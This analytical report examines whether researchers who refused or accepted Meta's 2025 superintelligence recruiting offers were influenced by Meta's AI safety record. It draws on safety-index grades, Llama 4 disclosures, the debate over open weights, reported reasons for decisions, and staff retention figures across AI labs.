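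SaferAI, a French risk-management nonprofit, also rated the frameworks. It scores each document on 65 criteria, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). A company gets 0 percent on a criterion it never mentions and 100 percent for exemplary measures. Meta scored 22 percent in July 2025, up from 14 percent the year before, according to MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025). Anthropic had the highest score, at only 35 percent. OpenAI scored 33 percent, Google DeepMind 20 percent and xAI 18 percent.

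On paper, then, Meta's policy was about as good as Google DeepMind's. Meta's next big release was a chance to see how it carried out that policy.

### How little Meta published about Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 two months after the framework. The second edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) compared what seven developers had published about the tests on their flagship models.

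Meta reported that it had tested Llama 4 for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, but it gave almost no detail about the tests and no numerical results. The staff found no tests of whether the model could speed up AI research, a capability that worries safety researchers because it could make progress harder to control. OpenAI named its tests for biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, and published results for each. Anthropic reported more than ten tests on biological and chemical risks alone.

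Meta disclosed less about its safety tests for Llama 4 than for Llama 3.1, for which it had at least described experiments with human volunteers. It may have tested Llama 4 thoroughly and kept the results private. But a researcher who compared the two releases would have seen that Meta published less just after promising to take catastrophic risks more seriously.

### A D in July 2025, too late for most of the known recruits

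The institute published the second edition on 17 July. By then Zuckerberg had already named his first eleven researchers and engineers, and Meta had confirmed that it had hired Ruoming Pang from Apple, so the grades were useful only to people who were still deciding. The grades also did not reflect Meta's superintelligence plans, because the experts finished grading in early July using evidence collected up to 24 June.

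| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall, December 2024** | C (2.13) | D+ (1.32) | D+ (1.55) | D- (0.75) | F (0.65) |
| **Overall, July 2025** | C+ (2.64) | C (2.10) | C- (1.76) | D (1.23) | D (1.06) |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C | C- | F | D |
| Current harms | B- | B | C+ | D+ | D+ |
| Safety frameworks | C | C | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Existential safety | D | F | D- | F | F |
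| Governance and accountability | A- | C- | D | C- | D- |
| Information sharing | A- | B | B | C+ | D |

The Future of Life Institute had raised Meta's overall grade from an F to a D, mostly because Meta now had a framework and did better on sharing information. Its grade for risk assessment fell from a D+ to a D. The two editions aren't strictly comparable, because the institute cut its indicators from 42 to 33 and changed some of the experts, but the lower risk assessment grade fits with how little Meta published about Llama 4. The institute gave Meta another D overall that December.

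The table also shows that an OpenAI researcher who consulted the index in June 2025 would have found OpenAI 0.67 points ahead of Meta. After 17 July, the gap was 1.04 points, about one full letter grade, mainly because OpenAI's score had risen more than Meta's.

In July, the experts also noted that Meta and xAI were the only companies in the index from G7 countries that had not reported on their risk management to the G7, a group of large democratic economies. They cited past incidents in which Meta and Google DeepMind had retaliated against employees who raised concerns. Such retaliation would matter to a researcher who doubted Meta's safety practices but hoped to improve them from inside.

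### The dispute over model weights

Meta's most distinctive safety decision was to publish its models' **weights**, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone could download, run and alter the Llama models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep the weights of their best models private (Fortune, 2026).

The institute's experts criticised Meta in both editions for releasing its models' weights. A user who has the weights can remove a model's safeguards with a little further training, and the developer cannot recall downloaded copies. In 2025 the institute advised Meta to invest much more in safety research, particularly in safeguards that survive this kind of tampering.

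The harm that open weights could do depends on how capable the models are. A November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones. Llama 4 had disappointed, which limited the danger from Meta's own models. But Meta was hiring people to bring it to the frontier. If they succeeded and Meta kept publishing weights, anyone could have obtained a frontier model and removed its safeguards. A researcher who objected to open weights therefore had reason to refuse Meta beyond the danger from its existing models.

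Meta regards openness as a safety measure. "Open sourcing AI is not optional; it is essential," it wrote in a blog post quoted in TechRadar's *Meta reveals what kinds of AI even it would think too risky*. Meta argues in the framework that outsiders can examine an open model, find problems the developer missed, and improve the methods for measuring risk. In 2024 Zuckerberg also argued that open models stop a few companies from holding all the power AI brings, according to Fortune (2025).

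Even critics of Meta at the institute acknowledged that open models may reduce the risk of concentrated power. They also credited Meta with letting people run a model on their own computers, which gives the best available privacy protection. CFG's *Beyond the binary* supports open models where society can manage the risks, and calls for public investment in monitoring and responding to misuse.

Publishing a model's weights makes it easier for criminals or terrorists to misuse it, but keeping them private leaves more power with a few companies. A researcher who worried more about concentrated power than misuse could have seen Meta's policy of publishing weights as a reason to join, even though it lowered the company's safety grade.

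However, recruits could not be sure the policy would last. At the end of July, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). By then, most of the known recruits had accepted their offers.

### Were the grades fair to Meta?

The Future of Life Institute's index graded Meta on what the company had published. A company that tests its models thoroughly but says little about it will do badly in such an index, and the institute's staff concede that they often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. They also can't verify what companies claim, so an honest company that publishes little may score worse than one that exaggerates.

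This objection explains only part of the gap. Without the information-sharing grade, Meta's July average stays at about 1.07 and OpenAI's falls from 2.10 to 1.91, which reduces OpenAI's lead from 1.04 points to 0.85. The risk assessment grade also depends heavily on published tests, and leaving it out as well reduces the lead to 0.76.

The grade for current harms relies more on outside evidence, including tests of finished models by researchers at Stanford University and security specialists at Cisco. Meta scored 1.65 and OpenAI 3.0, a wider gap than in the overall grades. If secrecy were Meta's main problem, it should have done relatively well here. Part of the gap may reflect the experts' disapproval of open weights, which they counted in this grade.

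Leaving out information sharing does move Meta slightly ahead of xAI, whose average drops to 1.02. The order of the bottom two companies depends on how much weight the institute gives to disclosure, so Meta's last place in December 2024 is not very meaningful.

The institute also has its own views on regulation. Its president, Max Tegmark, campaigns for binding safety standards, and the experts marked companies down for lobbying against regulation. Someone who thought such regulation harmful would not agree that opposing it made Meta less safe. The institute chose the experts, doesn't publish their individual grades, and let them decide how much weight to give each piece of evidence. In 2024 the evidence included whether companies offset their carbon emissions, which Meta did.

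These are good reasons to doubt small differences between companies. They don't undermine the finding that Meta published less about dangerous capabilities than Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, because anyone can check that by reading what the four companies released.

The researchers Meta wanted most also depended less on public evidence than the institute did. A researcher whom Zuckerberg had invited to his home could ask him, or former colleagues who already worked at Meta, how the company tested its models. They may not have asked, but Meta's secrecy did not necessarily prevent them from finding out.

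### What researchers thought of Meta

The best evidence of what AI researchers in general believed is still the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, in which they trusted Facebook least among American technology companies. Grades from a panel of safety experts don't measure the views of this wider group.

The respondents were published researchers, like many of the people Meta later recruited, but the survey was nearly six years old by the summer of 2025. When they answered, ChatGPT did not exist, Facebook had not released a Llama model, and many of the engineers who now build frontier models were students. Nobody seems to have surveyed AI researchers on the same question since, so it is unclear whether their opinion of Meta had improved.

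The distrust in 2019 may also have been more about privacy and social media than about catastrophic risk, the main focus of the institute's grades. Either concern could deter a researcher from joining Meta.

What Meta could have done to win researchers over depends on which worry they had. If they were worried about catastrophic risk, Meta could have published detailed test results or let outsiders check its models before release. If they disliked what Facebook and Instagram do to privacy or to children, Meta would have had to change the business that was paying for its AI research, and better testing of Llama would not have helped. The two worries can overlap, since Meta builds its AI into those same apps. The reports that its chatbots had inappropriate conversations could have troubled researchers who had never thought about biological weapons.

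Researchers can also object to one part of a company's work and accept another. Respondents to the 2019 survey overwhelmingly opposed AI researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but were less opposed to other military uses, particularly logistics. Similarly, someone could have disapproved of Instagram and still been happy to train language models at Meta.

### How far Meta differed from the recruits' old employers

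Anthropic contrasted most sharply with Meta. It scored 1.58 points higher overall in July 2025 and almost three points higher on governance, where the experts praised its legal structure, which is designed to limit the pressure for short-term profit.

Google DeepMind scored 0.70 points higher than Meta. It published far more about its tests, but the experts gave the two companies the same grade for their frameworks and nearly the same score for governance. The index did not include Apple, so Pang and the colleagues who followed him had no Apple grade to compare with Meta's.

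Most of the known recruits came from OpenAI, which the experts scored higher than Meta in every subject. On existential safety, both companies got an F, OpenAI with 0.67 points and Meta with 0.33. But OpenAI's reputation for safety was getting worse. One of the experts wrote in July that OpenAI had become less focused on safety over the past year and had lost most of its safety researchers.

An OpenAI researcher who cared about testing and openness had a clear reason to stay. One who mainly feared that people would lose control of superhuman AI would have found no credible plan to prevent it at either company.

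## What reasons did researchers give for refusing or accepting?

Very few of the people who refused Meta have publicly explained why. Most of the reported reasons come second-hand from executives, investors, academics and unnamed insiders, who cite Meta's leaders, its products, its layoffs, and the shares or sense of purpose that researchers already had elsewhere. Nobody quoted by name in these accounts cited Meta's safety record.

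### The refusals at Thinking Machines Lab

The best-known refusals came from Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded in February 2025. In July, WIRED reported that Meta had offered one of the lab's researchers $1 billion over several years and others $200 million to $500 million over four years, according to NDTV's *Top AI Researcher At Thinking Machines Lab Turns Down Meta's $1 Billion*. Nobody had accepted at that point.

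Meta disputed the report. Its spokesperson, Andy Stone, said that it had made offers to only a handful of people at the lab and that one offer was "sizeable", but that "the details are off" (TechRepublic, *Meta’s Reported Billion-Dollar AI Poaching Attempt Failed*, 2025). Outlook Business' *Mira Murati’s AI Start-Up TML's Researchers Reject Meta’s $1 Billion Job Offer* reports that the lab's 50-person team declined unanimously, but if Stone is right, perhaps only five people received and refused offers.

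NDTV attributes two reasons to unnamed employees of the lab. Some had doubts about Wang, the head of MSL, because of his leadership style and limited experience. Others disliked Meta's product plans. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human mental abilities, and thought Meta was more interested in generating content for Facebook and Instagram. It isn't clear whether the people who voiced these doubts had received offers themselves.

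Both complaints are plausible. Industry insiders quoted in Hayden Field's *Meta is trying to win the AI race with money* (The Verge, 2025) had already questioned Wang's appointment, pointing out that Scale doesn't build frontier models and that Wang has no background in AI research. Zuckerberg gave some support to the complaint about products. In an interview that July, he showed less interest in using AI for "grand problems" than the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Information's *Zuckerberg Says His AI Will Solve ‘Simpler Things’ Than Its Rivals* (2025).

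TechRepublic offers a third explanation, that the researchers refused because of the lab's mission. But it quotes nobody from the lab and seems to be guessing.

None of these accounts mentions Meta's safety record, although people at the lab were well placed to judge it. NDTV lists safety among the lab's priorities, and the lab's founding team included Lilian Weng, whom TechRepublic describes as a respected figure in the field. NDTV also lists open-source work as a priority, so the lab's staff may have been less concerned about Meta's open models than were the experts who graded Meta for the Future of Life Institute.

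Some people from the lab later joined Meta, including Andrew Tulloch, the best-known person to refuse. Luke Metz, who was at the lab in July 2025, went back to OpenAI in January 2026 and moved to MSL that August, where he reports to Wang, according to The Next Web's *Meta hired Luke Metz seven months after OpenAI hired him back*. It isn't clear whether Meta had approached Metz in 2025.

### Layoffs, long hours and lost prestige

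Researchers had other complaints about Meta before the Thinking Machines story broke. On 12 June, two days after the recruiting plan became public, Goldman (2025) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg has an AI talent problem* that several people had already turned Zuckerberg down and taken jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic. Her source was Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, who had heard from several of the people Zuckerberg tried to recruit. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so Das had some interest in a story that researchers preferred it.

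One complaint was about job security rather than AI safety. In January 2025 Zuckerberg told staff that he would "move out low-performers faster", and Meta then laid off about 3,600 people, roughly 5 percent of its workforce. An unnamed AI researcher told Goldman that people didn't trust Meta after these cuts.

Erik Meijer, a senior director of engineering who left Meta in 2024, thought the problem was prestige. He told Goldman that Meta had no leaders who were good at turning research into products, and that high pay would not keep people if their peers saw the company as "a black mark on your resume". He was talking about Meta's failure to keep up with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek, though a poor safety reputation could also produce such a mark.

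The fullest first-hand account comes from an engineer whom Hayden Field interviewed in July. He worked for a startup that a leading AI company had bought. Meta's recruiters had been messaging him for months, but he never pursued a job at Meta, which was offering $1 million to $1.4 million a year for many AI jobs. Friends had told him that Meta expected people to sacrifice either their values or their lives outside work, and that its engineers were working around the clock to catch up. He also suspected that much of the pay would depend on subjective performance ratings, which managers could use against him.

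His friends' remark about values might have been related to safety, but the article doesn't say so. He summed up his decision in terms of overwork: "You're expected to give pretty much your whole self to Meta AI." He was also giving up only a few hundred thousand dollars a year, so his reasons may not be much of a guide to why others refused $100 million.

### Shares that might be worth more than Meta's offer

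A researcher can turn down an enormous offer for purely financial reasons. Ajay Agrawal, a professor of entrepreneurship at the University of Toronto, has talked to some of the researchers whom AI companies were competing for. Many of them owned shares in a younger company and were betting that those would end up worth more than the offer, he says in MacLellan (2025), *What makes people say no to a $100 million job offer?*

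Investors valued Thinking Machines Lab at $12 billion in the summer of 2025, before it had released a product. Suppose that a researcher there owned 1 percent of it, worth $120 million on paper, and Meta offered her $200 million over four years. If she expected the lab to be worth more than $20 billion by the end of that time, she would do better to stay. At $30 billion her stake would be worth $300 million. (This ignores the risk that the lab fails, any change in Meta's share price, and the new shares that startups issue as they grow, which would shrink her percentage.)

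The same calculation makes a refusal of $1 billion harder to explain. For their stake to match that offer, someone who owned 1 percent of a lab would need it to be valued at $100 billion, though a founder with 5 percent would again need only $20 billion.

*Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* mentions that Meta paid recruits for the shares they gave up. Such payments would only partly weaken this motive, because Meta would presumably pay close to the current value, and a researcher who expects her shares to triple will still feel that she is losing money. OpenAI's staff had recently seen a rise of that size. One source told Hayden Field that the price of a unit of OpenAI equity rose from $67 in May 2023 to $210 at the end of 2024.

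Other researchers may already be too rich for the sums to matter. Another of Hayden Field's sources estimated that at least a few hundred top researchers and engineers could afford to retire, and would join only a company whose vision and leaders they believed in. Das agreed that many "have too much money already", but said more researchers are "mercenary" than admit it. If Field's source is right, higher pay alone won't draw researchers this wealthy to a company with a bad reputation.

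### Mission pull or an objection to Meta?

Several accounts attribute refusals to researchers' loyalty to their own company's mission, which is different from an objection to Meta's safety record. If Meta adopted the best safety practices in the industry overnight, someone who had refused because of its record would now consider the job, but someone who was attached to Anthropic's mission would probably still refuse, and would turn down the same money from Google or Apple too.

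The most quoted remark about Meta's offers, which describes the pull of a lab's mission, was made by Anthropic co-founder Benjamin Mann on an episode of Lenny's Podcast in July 2025. Some press reports credit it to another Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan, but Lenny's Newsletter's *Anthropic co-founder on quitting OpenAI, AGI predictions, $100M talent wars, 20% unemployment* identifies Mann as the guest, and a transcript, *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* (2025), has the remark under his name.

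According to Mann, colleagues who get offers from Meta reason that the best case there is "that we make money", while at Anthropic they could affect the future of humanity. Better safety testing at Meta would not change that comparison much. His remark is critical of Meta, but the criticism is that working there wouldn't matter, which is almost the opposite of saying that Meta is building something dangerous.

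Mann said he wouldn't want such an offer "if it came to me", which implies that he hadn't received one and so wasn't explaining a refusal of his own. He also said that other people have different circumstances and that he didn't hold it against anyone who accepted. He would probably have spoken less gently if he thought joining Meta was seriously wrong.

In the same interview Mann, like Amodei, said that they had left OpenAI because safety "wasn't the top priority there". He was willing to criticize OpenAI's conduct, but when the host asked about Meta's offers, he talked about Anthropic's mission and did not make the same criticism of Meta.

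When MacLellan asked about the competition for staff, though, Anthropic replied that people choose it partly for its "commitment to AI safety" and the quality of its research. One of Hayden Field's sources called its "mission-driven safety focus" a convincing pitch to recruits. If that's right, Anthropic's safety reputation helps it keep researchers whom Meta wants. But these researchers could be comparing Anthropic with every other developer. If so, Meta would gain little by improving its safety record from poor to average.

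Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said on a podcast in December 2025 that Meta had tried to recruit half of his direct reports and that all of them had refused. According to Roytburg (2025) in *Inside Silicon Valley’s ‘soup wars’*, Chen said researchers stay because they believe in OpenAI's direction and its chances of reaching AGI first. He said he had not heard anyone, even among people with offers from Meta, say that Meta would get there first.

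Chen wanted OpenAI to look like the winning side, and he didn't say how many people report to him. According to Benzinga, he also said that these refusals came before Meta had hired anyone from OpenAI, so they don't show how his team responded once colleagues started leaving. Even if his explanation is accurate, it has little to do with safety. A researcher who wants to work wherever AGI arrives first might leave for Meta if its models took the lead, whatever its safety record.

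Some researchers also told Agrawal that they cared less about money than about working on something that "could shape the future of civilization". He adds that Google, Meta and Microsoft have been around long enough to accumulate scandals and ethical crises, while newer companies "don't have the baggage". Of the statements attributed to named people, this is the closest to an objection to Meta's record. But Agrawal applies it to all three companies and doesn't mention AI safety, and it seems to be his own analysis, not something a researcher told him.

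Researchers can also leave Meta because another company's mission appeals to them. In *Why I Joined humans&*, Mireshghallah describes talking to a co-founder of the startup humans& on a Thursday and resigning from Meta the following Monday. Mireshghallah was drawn to the co-founder's idea of building models around people's long-term good, which matched Mireshghallah's own views.

### Why people said yes

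Recruits said little in public about why they joined. Trapit Bansal, who came from OpenAI, announced on X that he was thrilled to join Meta and that "Superintelligence is now in sight", according to The American Bazaar (2025). Lucas Beyer said he would stay in Zurich when he confirmed his move, The Decoder reported. This may have made the decision easier, but he didn't present it as a reason.

Rishabh Agarwal joined Meta in April 2025, before MSL existed, and then moved to the superintelligence team. The Decoder reports that he praised Meta's talent and computing power in a farewell message when he left in August. People tend to be polite in such messages, but he no longer needed to promote the company.

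Friends of two senior recruits, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, told The Economist that the pair liked the generous terms, the excitement of working for a major AI company, and the money and computing power that Meta would give them (*Mark Zuckerberg is spending megabucks on an AI hiring spree*, 2025).

Zuckerberg's account is similar, though he plays down the pay. He told The Information that Meta could offer more computing power per researcher than its competitors. He also said many scientists like to "start from a clean slate" in a small group, as Outlook Business' *Zuckerberg Says Autonomy & Access to Compute Power, Not Pay* reports.

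It isn't clear that Meta had an advantage in computing power over the companies it recruited from. Goldman reported that many top researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already had all the computing power they could want, while The Information described OpenAI as sometimes short of chips. Startups could give most of their chips to research because they had few customers to serve, but they may have struggled to buy enough of them, according to Fortune (2026). Zuckerberg's pitch should therefore have worked well at Thinking Machines Lab, a startup, but it failed there in July 2025.

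Some recruits may also have wanted to get away from their old employer. A source familiar with OpenAI told Hayden Field that its staff had become "less anchored to the institution itself" after Altman's dismissal and return, the departures to Anthropic and changes in the company's governance. OpenAI had also upset staff with policies that seemed to threaten former employees' shares. A researcher who had lost faith in its leaders might have seen less moral difference between OpenAI and Meta than their safety grades suggest. None of the known recruits seems to have said this publicly.

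### Who named safety

The first table covers refusals. Everyone in it was explaining other people's decisions, except the engineer and perhaps the staff of Thinking Machines Lab.

| Who gave the reason | First-hand? | Interest | Reason given | Was safety named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed staff of Thinking Machines Lab, in NDTV | Unclear | Their lab gains if colleagues stay | Distrust of Wang's leadership; distaste for Meta's products | No |
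| Unnamed engineer, in Hayden Field | Yes | None obvious | Overwork, pay tied to ratings, unspecified "values" | No |
| Unnamed insiders, in Hayden Field | No | Unknown | Wanting an employer who shares their values | Yes, as one possible value |
| Unnamed AI researcher, in Goldman | No | Unknown | Fear of instability after the layoffs | No |
| Erik Meijer, in Goldman | No | Had left Meta | Low prestige, weak leadership, instability | No |
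| Deedy Das, in Goldman | No | His firm invested in Anthropic | Too rich to be bought; want good colleagues and products that work | No |
| Ajay Agrawal, in MacLellan | No, but he had talked to researchers | None obvious | Gains from present shares; mission pull; big companies' past scandals | No |
| Anthropic, in MacLellan | No | Wants to recruit and keep staff | Mission pull; quality of research | Yes, as a strength of Anthropic |
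| Benjamin Mann, in *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* | No | Co-founded Anthropic | Mission pull | No |
| Mark Chen, in Roytburg | No | OpenAI executive | Belief that OpenAI will reach AGI first | No |

Safety does not appear in the reported reasons for accepting either.

| Who gave the reason | First-hand? | Interest | Reason given | Was safety named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trapit Bansal, in The American Bazaar | Yes | Starting a job at Meta | Superintelligence within reach | No |
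| Rishabh Agarwal, in The Decoder | Yes, though on leaving | Staying on good terms | Colleagues and computing power | No |
| Friends of Friedman and Gross, in The Economist | No | Close to both men | Pay, excitement, computing power | No |
| Mark Zuckerberg, in The Information and Outlook Business | No | Recruiting | Computing power, small team, fresh start | No |
| Unnamed source, in Hayden Field | No | Unknown | Weaker loyalty to OpenAI after its turmoil | No |

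No named person in the tables cited Meta's safety record. But the tables contain only what a few reporters heard and printed, and someone may have raised safety in a post or interview that these reporters missed. The tables also contain no named person explaining their own refusal of an offer. MacLellan asked Tulloch and several others who had reportedly turned down huge packages, and none would talk.

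### What the silence could mean

Researchers who may want to work for Meta later have a reason to keep a moral objection private. Metz, for example, worked at three AI companies within a year, and he would have found the last move more awkward if he had publicly called Meta reckless. Some researchers may also have been unable to speak freely. In July 2025 OpenAI said that some of the offers to its staff restricted discussion of them, and that others expired within hours. OpenAI was losing people and wanted the offers to look unfair, but if it was right, researchers whose offers expired that quickly had little time to look into Meta's safety record.

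Objections to Meta's safety record could easily stay hidden. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 people refused Meta, five of them because of its safety record. If each of the five had a one-in-ten chance of saying so publicly, the chance that all five stayed silent would be 59 percent (0.9 to the fifth power). If each had an even chance of speaking up, it would be only 3 percent. The failure of MacLellan's requests suggests that the one-in-ten chance is more realistic.

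People can also exaggerate their principles, since refusing a fortune on ethical grounds sounds better than refusing it because one's shares might triple. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, told Hayden Field that engineers she hires often care less about a pay rise than about not "contributing to a worse world". They may mean it, but they are talking to a prospective employer who works on responsible AI.

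No named person has complained about Meta's safety record, though more such complaints would be expected if this kind of exaggeration were common. This is probably because talking about a mission makes a researcher look just as good and offends nobody. A researcher who says she believes in Anthropic's work sounds principled, pleases her employer and keeps open the chance of another offer from Meta.

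Pay is another example of a reason people may not mention even when it matters to them. Bansal's announcement doesn't mention it, and Zuckerberg preferred to talk about computing power, yet hardly anyone would conclude that pay was irrelevant to people joining Meta. Researchers who turned Meta down may also have avoided mentioning safety out of tact.

Anthropic's silence is harder to explain this way. The company had a strong incentive to publicise a researcher who turned down Meta over safety, and could have done so without naming them. Mann criticised OpenAI on this same point. If his colleagues had often told him that they were refusing Meta because it was careless, he would probably have mentioned it when the host asked about Meta's offers.

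## Did companies with stronger safety reputations lose fewer people to Meta?

Few researchers explained their decisions, so this section looks at which companies they left. Anthropic, which had the best safety grade, lost very few people to Meta, and OpenAI lost the most. That is consistent with researchers comparing employers on safety, but most of the other companies don't fit the pattern, and Anthropic's staff also had strong financial reasons to stay.

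### How many people each company lost

OpenAI is larger than Anthropic, so a fair comparison needs to divide the number of people who left each company for MSL by the number who could have left. Nobody has published either number.

Meta's memo and later press reports name 12 people who moved from OpenAI to MSL in 2025. *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta* (Jackson, 2025) names two engineers, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, who reportedly left Anthropic for MSL.

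No developer has said how many researchers it employed in mid-2025, and even total staff numbers have to come from other dates. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023, and Anthropic had more than 2,500 in August 2026, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*. Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks AI staff through public information, estimates that research and engineering staff grew by about 97 percent a year at OpenAI and 152 percent at Anthropic (Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). If total staff grew at the same rates, the sums come out as follows:

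| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Reported staff | 770 in November 2023 | 2,500 in August 2026 |
| Adjustment to June 2025 | Add 19 months of growth | Take away 14 months of growth |
| Estimated staff in June 2025 | 2,250 | 850 |
| Known moves to MSL in 2025 | 12 | 2 |
| Share of staff lost to MSL | 0.53 percent | 0.24 percent |

On these figures, OpenAI lost people to Meta at a little over twice Anthropic's rate, but this is based on only 14 moves. If staff at the two companies had been equally likely to move to Meta, a split at least this uneven would have occurred by chance about one time in five.

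The staff estimates could also be far off. OpenAI's rate would match Anthropic's if OpenAI had about 5,100 employees, or if a much smaller share of its employees were researchers.

The count of moves is incomplete too. In July 2025 the investor Deedy Das posted a list of 44 people said to work in Meta's superintelligence team, which he attributed to an anonymous Meta employee. According to Neowin's *Meta's Superintelligence team staffed by 50% Chinese talent, 40% ex-OpenAI*, 40 percent of them came from OpenAI, 20 percent from Google DeepMind and 15 percent from Scale AI. About 18 people would then have left OpenAI for the team, raising its loss rate to 0.8 percent. Nobody has confirmed the list, and Das's firm has invested in Anthropic.

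Some counts may also be too high, because some people the press listed as recruits never started. According to *What’s really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs*, Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal never took roles in TBD Lab, the MSL group they had supposedly left.

Google DeepMind's loss rate is harder to estimate. Zuckerberg's memo names two recruits from there, and the leaked list implies about nine. Keenable's *Since 2025, frontier-lab talent has flowed one way* (2026), an automated tally, counts five up to August 2026. DeepMind's rate would match Anthropic's if it lost five people from a staff of about 2,100, or nine from about 3,800. So DeepMind may have lost people to Meta at as low a rate as Anthropic did, despite a much lower safety grade.

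### What SignalFire measured before the hiring spree

The most widely quoted figures on how well AI companies keep their staff come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm. It published them on 20 May, three weeks before news of Meta's recruiting drive broke, so they can't show how anyone responded to Meta's offers.

SignalFire used public LinkedIn profiles to find people who had joined each company at least two years earlier, and calculated what share of them were still there at the end of their second year. The share was 80 percent at Anthropic, 78 percent at DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta.

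The figures for this measure cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, as Jackson correctly reports. Two Fortune articles, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) and *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million* (Burleigh, 2025), wrongly describe it as the retention rate for employees hired over the last two years, most of whom had not yet had the chance to stay for two years.

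The rates include all employees, and LinkedIn doesn't list Meta's AI division separately, so the 64 percent covers everyone at Meta, including its advertising salespeople. The rates also don't distinguish between people who resigned and people who were dismissed. Meta's figure is therefore a poor guide to how its AI researchers felt about the company.

The four companies rank in the same order on retention as in the Future of Life Institute's December 2024 safety grades, but the gaps between them differ in size. Anthropic was well ahead of DeepMind on safety but only two percentage points ahead on retention. DeepMind was barely ahead of OpenAI on safety but 11 points ahead on retention.

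SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and for DeepMind the ratio was nearly 11 to 1. SignalFire doesn't say whether it adjusted these ratios for company size. If it only counted people, size accounts for part of the gap. Suppose that 1 percent of the staff at OpenAI and at Anthropic moved to the other company each year. With the staff numbers estimated above, about 23 people would go to Anthropic and about nine to OpenAI, a ratio of 2.6 to 1 even though staff at both companies were equally likely to switch.

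That still leaves much of the 8 to 1 ratio unexplained. SignalFire's explanations are that Anthropic was the "hot new startup", that it gave researchers autonomy and flexible working, and that engineers liked using its Claude models. SignalFire doesn't mention safety, but Nolan does, and gives Jan Leike's move from OpenAI as an example.

### Newer figures

The text of SignalFire's next annual report, published in June 2026, gives no retention rates for individual AI companies (SignalFire, 2026). The newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer reused the 2025 figures when it wrote about Anthropic's retention in 2026.

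Zeki's data are newer and cover only research and advanced engineering roles, which makes them more relevant. Nolan reports that 22 people joined Anthropic in 2025 for each one who left. The ratio was 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 3 to 1 at Meta.

These ratios depend on how many people a company hires as well as how many leave. A company that loses 50 researchers has a ratio of 22 to 1 if it hires 1,100, and 3 to 1 if it hires 150. The startups' short histories also make their retention difficult to judge, according to Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025).

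Zeki's growth rates allow a rough correction for this. If Anthropic began the year with 100 researchers and grew by 152 percent, it added a net 152 people. With 22 arrivals for each departure, its net gain was 21 people per departure, so about seven people left during the year. The same calculation for OpenAI, which grew by 97 percent, gives about 21 departures for every 100 researchers it had at the start of the year.

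The correction is rough because the growth rates seem to be averages over several years. If OpenAI grew by only 50 percent in 2025, about 11 of every 100 left. Even so, the corrected figures are better evidence than the count of 14 moves for the claim that OpenAI had more trouble than Anthropic keeping researchers. But they cover departures to every destination, so OpenAI's problem extended beyond losing people to Meta.

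### Amodei's explanation

Amodei said on the Big Technology Podcast (2025) at the end of July that Meta had hired "a lot fewer people from Anthropic" than from other companies, and that this was "not for lack of trying". He said he had spoken to many colleagues who turned down Meta's offers, including some who refused even to talk to Zuckerberg.

Amodei had also told the whole company that it would not raise anyone's pay to match an outside offer. Anthropic assigns each recruit a level that determines their pay, and doesn't negotiate. He thought it unfair to pay someone ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague because Zuckerberg had happened to pick their name. He also thought that refusing to match offers brought the staff together, and that Meta was "trying to buy something that cannot be bought", namely belief in the mission.

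Anthropic's policy makes its low losses more impressive. According to Nolan, OpenAI had reportedly offered some researchers bonuses of more than $2 million and at least $20 million in extra equity not to join Safe Superintelligence. If OpenAI responded to Meta in the same way, it lost more people than Anthropic despite paying to keep them.

Amodei gave a fuller explanation on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by Stripe co-founder John Collison. He attributed Anthropic's success to belief in its mission and in "the upside of the equity". He also said that Anthropic had lost relatively few people to MSL even after allowing for its size, which agrees with the estimate above.

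He added that the official retention figures understate Anthropic's lead, because every company loses some people it is happy to see go. His argument is sound if the share of such people is similar at each company. By SignalFire's measure, 20 percent of Anthropic's recruits and 33 percent of OpenAI's left within two years. If each company was glad to lose 10 percent of its recruits, Anthropic's unwanted losses were 10 percent and OpenAI's were 23 percent, more than twice as high.

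Amodei made these statements while recruiting staff and raising money, and he gave no numbers for offers or refusals. But mentioning the equity went against his interest, since a purely idealistic explanation would have made Anthropic look better, so the second version is more believable than the first.

### Cases where safety and other explanations come apart

If a reputation for safety protected companies from Meta's recruiting, the companies that had one should have lost hardly any people, and the others should have lost more.

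Thinking Machines Lab is the clearest exception. In July 2025 it was five months old and had released no product, so it had almost no safety record, yet none of its roughly 50 staff had accepted Meta's offers. People there had complained about Meta's leadership and product plans. But Keenable counts four moves from the lab to Meta by August 2026, or 8 percent of a 50-person team, many times OpenAI's rate. Keenable's software compiled the tally from public sources and nobody checked it, but even two moves would be 4 percent. Safety reputation probably doesn't explain either the early refusals or the later departures.

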